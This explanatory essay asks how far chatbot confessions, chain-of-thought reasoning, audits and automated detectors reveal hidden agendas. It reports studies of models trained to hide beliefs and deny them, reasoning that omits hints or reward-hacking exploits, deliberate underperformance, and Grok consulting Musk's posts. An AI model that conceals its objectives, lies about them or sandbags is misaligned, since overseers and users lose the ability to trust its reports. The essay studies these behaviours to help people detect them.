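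A user could instead ask how the chatbot would behave in some situation, which sounds less like an accusation. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine tests, which covered behaviour such as giving in to pushback and lying under pressure. There was almost no correlation (0.04). It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but they did about as well (0.28) when asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do. The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves. If Northfield's chatbot says that it wouldn't favour a sponsor, its answer probably describes what chatbots in general are supposed to do and understates the chance that this one would misbehave.

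### A search in the log

Better evidence about Grok came in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. In *Grok* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The on-screen log showed Grok searching X for Musk's posts on the subject before it answered "Israel". Other users got similar results. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025), Grok also looked up Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not when someone asked for the best type of mango.

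A logged search is stronger evidence than a confession because it records something the system did. Grok's software had to run the logged query to get Musk's posts, so the query wasn't an explanation invented afterwards for a suspicious user.

The log doesn't show that anyone told Grok to consult Musk. The system prompt that Grok repeated to Willison called for sources representing all sides of a controversy and didn't mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model had connected its name with xAI, and xAI with Musk, its owner. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later, saying the model searched for the company's views "to align itself with the company".

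Grok responded differently after a small change in wording, which supports this explanation. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran several searches and compared both sides at length. An owner who wanted to spread his views would presumably want them to influence both answers. In another user's test, Grok looked for its own past statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". xAI also added an instruction not to base answers on Musk's stated beliefs, which it would have had less reason to do if it had been pleased with the behaviour.

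So the searches are strong evidence that Musk's opinions could influence Grok's answers, but weak evidence that he or xAI had arranged this. The first point matters more to a user who wanted an independent answer.

A log could provide even more evidence in the heater case. If it recorded the chatbot opening the regulator's recall notice just before denying the recall, the user could rule out a failure to find the page. The chatbot might still have misread the notice, so the user should ask again and also ask about a rival's recalled heater. A log with nothing suspicious is less informative, because the company decides what the log displays.

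### Whether the written reasoning explains the answer

Grok also wrote, next to its searches, that Musk's stance "could provide context". Many models write out their reasoning like this, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may leave out whatever determined the answer, even though it looks like a record of the model's thinking.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues of whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a suggestion that the user preferred a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When training led models to exploit flaws in how their answers were scored, their reasoning mentioned those flaws less than 2% of the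 time.

Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. Among answers influenced by the hint, the share whose reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but the range across models is much wider, so written reasoning is far more informative for some models than for others.

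These figures suggest how much a user can learn when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a sponsor. Suppose a sponsor's instruction influences a model in the same way as one of these hints, and a model without such an instruction never mentions one. A user who initially saw a 2% chance of such an instruction would then lower that estimate to only 1.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but to 0.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

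The final answer reveals less than the reasoning. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, but the gap may also arise because answers are shorter and leave out most of the working. Either way, users miss most of the acknowledgements when a company doesn't show the reasoning, as some don't.

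Cooney and colleagues trained a model to assume that the user was female and to deny doing so. When asked directly, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user's gender and should deny knowing, then answered that it had no information. An AI judge that read the reasoning of such models was right 82% of the time, averaged over lies and honest answers. Three detectors that relied on the models' internal activity or word probabilities were right between 50% and 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the judge had an advantage, because the study kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A model trained to leave the belief out of its reasoning too would be harder to catch.

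The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models sometimes give the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. For example, a chatbot might say yes both when asked whether heater A is safer than heater B and when asked whether B is safer than A, with a plausible argument for each. At least one of those arguments can't have justified its answer. A user can notice this without access to the model's internals, but it shows only that the reasoning is unreliable, not that anyone benefits.

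### Training models to confess

Developers have tried to make confessions more reliable through training. A model that admits to taking a shortcut may get a lower score for its work, which discourages admissions. In December 2025 OpenAI published work on "confessions", in which a model writes its main answer and then a separate report on whether it misbehaved. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that OpenAI rewarded the report's honesty separately from the answer's quality, and that the trained models seldom failed to report misbehaviour. It also describes a related method in which models trained to admit simple factual mistakes went on to admit hidden objectives more often.

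*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter can't change how the model normally behaves. In OpenAI's method, the same weights produce both the answer and the confession, so training one could affect the other.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) also used an add-on. They planted known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks, in hundreds of copies of a model, and trained a single add-on to make each copy describe its own behaviour. They then tested it on a new model with 52 planted habits, all serving a hidden aim of getting high scores from the automated graders used in training. The model admitted to two of the habits without the add-on and 16 with it, but it never stated the aim that connected them.

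The add-on also produced false confessions. Of its reports on two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33.0% described some form of underperformance, but so did 15.8% of its reports on models with other planted behaviours. Such a report therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which would raise a 2% suspicion of deliberate underperformance to about 4%.

These methods mostly help developers and outside auditors who can retrain a model. A heater company that wanted to hide a recall from its customers would have no reason to train its chatbot to disclose that it was hiding one.

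### Auditors who didn't know what to look for

Shenoy and colleagues' test model was a copy of one that Marks and colleagues built in 2025 for a contest between auditors. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams investigated the original without knowing its hidden aim, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages through an API.

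An ordinary user has limited access, like the fourth team, and usually less time and skill. But four teams are too few to show that access made the difference. If each team had been equally likely to be the one that failed, there would still have been a one in four chance that the team with the least access would fail.

*AuditBench* provides far more data, from 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each model and trained it not to admit it. The behaviours included self-promotion, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then tried to identify each model's hidden behaviour. When it could only chat with the model, one of its ten guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which automatically ran many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Shenoy and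 colleagues reported 59% for their add-on.

Tools for examining a model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools, so lacking access to the weights may hurt users less than they would expect. Users still have less control over a chatbot than this auditor had, and they are less likely to keep questioning it. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

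The auditor easily found habits that appeared in ordinary conversation, such as flattery. But chatting alone rarely revealed that one model gave uncritical praise only to people who seemed to be Anthropic researchers. A commercial agenda could be just as selective. If a heater company's chatbot hid the recall only from people about to buy, a general audit might miss the omission, but an actual buyer could notice it.

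These success rates make the auditor look more accurate than it was, because an attempt counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. A successful auditor could therefore have made nine false accusations. Every model was also hiding something, so the main results don't show how often the auditor would accuse a model that was hiding nothing. False leads were clearly a problem. When one tool altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

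People are also better at finding an agenda once they know it is there. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team tried to identify which models were deliberately underperforming. Several techniques looked promising only after the game had ended and the researchers knew the answers. The researchers warn that this isn't strong evidence the techniques would have worked during the game. The same caution applies when a user reads about a scandal and then finds signs of it in old conversations.

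### Why automated detectors raise false alarms

An AI system can check far more answers than a person can, so a regulator or consumer group might want to use one to look for answers that steer users. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested this idea in *Unknown Unknowns* on ten kinds of "hidden intention", including commercial and political manipulation, emotional pressure, false claims of expertise, invented consensus and strategic vagueness.

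They first looked for examples in real models, giving three models five prompts for each category. Every model produced at least one example. But a response can fit the pattern without anyone having intended it. One of their examples of commercial manipulation comes from a tiny model that was asked to choose between two makes of car and wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet". That could easily be a garbled sentence, and nothing suggests a rival carmaker paid for it.

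Srivastav and colleagues generated equal numbers of answers with and without obvious steering and asked other language models to judge which were steered. The judges did fairly well when they knew which kind of steering to look for. GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the steered answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. When it had to look for any kind of manipulation, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%.

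Those figures still sound usable, but steering is probably much rarer outside the laboratory. Let π be the share of answers that are steered. The share of flagged answers that really are steered, known as the precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.80\,\pi}{0.80\,\pi + 0.19\,(1-\pi)}$$

In the experiment, half of the answers were steered, and about 81% of GPT-4.1's flags were correct. If only 1% were steered, 10,000 answers would include 100 steered ones, and GPT-4.1 would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 1,881 of the 9,900 clean answers, so only about 4% of its flags, or one in 25, would be correct.

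Judges that raised fewer false alarms missed more steered answers. OpenAI's o3 wrongly flagged only 3% of clean answers in the open setting but missed 52% of the steered ones. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but flagged 66% of the clean answers. Compared with GPT-4.1, the newer GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged fewer clean answers (10%) but missed more steered ones (27%). Models released since the test may do better, but real steering may be subtler than the obvious examples it used.

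A detector too unreliable to judge a single answer can still be useful for comparing large groups. Suppose a consumer group uses GPT-4.1 to check 1,000 answers about the company's heaters and 1,000 about a rival's. If neither set contained steering, the detector should wrongly flag about 190 answers in each. If it flagged 370 in the first set and 190 in the second, and the questions were equivalent, false alarms alone would be a poor explanation for the difference. The group would have good reason to read the answers, but not proof that anyone had arranged the difference.

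### What a confession, a denial and a clean audit are worth

A chatbot's confession to having hidden instructions is only a reason to investigate. Suppose a user thinks there is a 2% chance that the heater company has told its chatbot to hide recalls, and that a chatbot with such instructions would admit it 20% of the time when asked. If a chatbot without such instructions falsely confessed 2.5% of the time, as in the worst of the Qwen results, a confession would have a likelihood ratio of 8 and raise the user's estimate to 14%. If it falsely confessed 20% of the time, as in the worst Llama result, the estimate would stay at 2%.

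Details can make a chatbot's confession much stronger evidence. If the chatbot quotes an instruction and other users independently see the same wording, the chatbot is unlikely to have made it up. If the company also confirms the instruction, as xAI did in February 2025, the user is relying mainly on that confirmation.

A denial is weaker evidence than a confession from a reliable model. At the Qwen rate, a denial would lower the suspicion only from 2% to about 1.6%, because most steered chatbots would deny their instructions too. If the company had trained its chatbot never to admit such instructions, a denial would not lower the suspicion at all.

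The value of a clean audit depends on how often the auditor would have missed a real agenda. Suppose you think there is a 2% chance that a system has a hidden agenda. If auditors caught hidden agendas as often as the chat-only auditor in *AuditBench* and never accused an innocent system, a clean result would lower that chance to 1.3%. With the best tool in that study, it would fall to about 0.85%, but neither result would come close to proving that the company is honest.

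An audit is more informative when it tests a specific suspicion. If an audit of recall answers had the same error rates as GPT-4.1 when told what to look for, a clean result would lower the probability that the suspicion is correct to about 0.3%. A heater buyer therefore has more reason to trust a test that asked about 50 real recalls than a general certificate that the chatbot has no hidden agenda.
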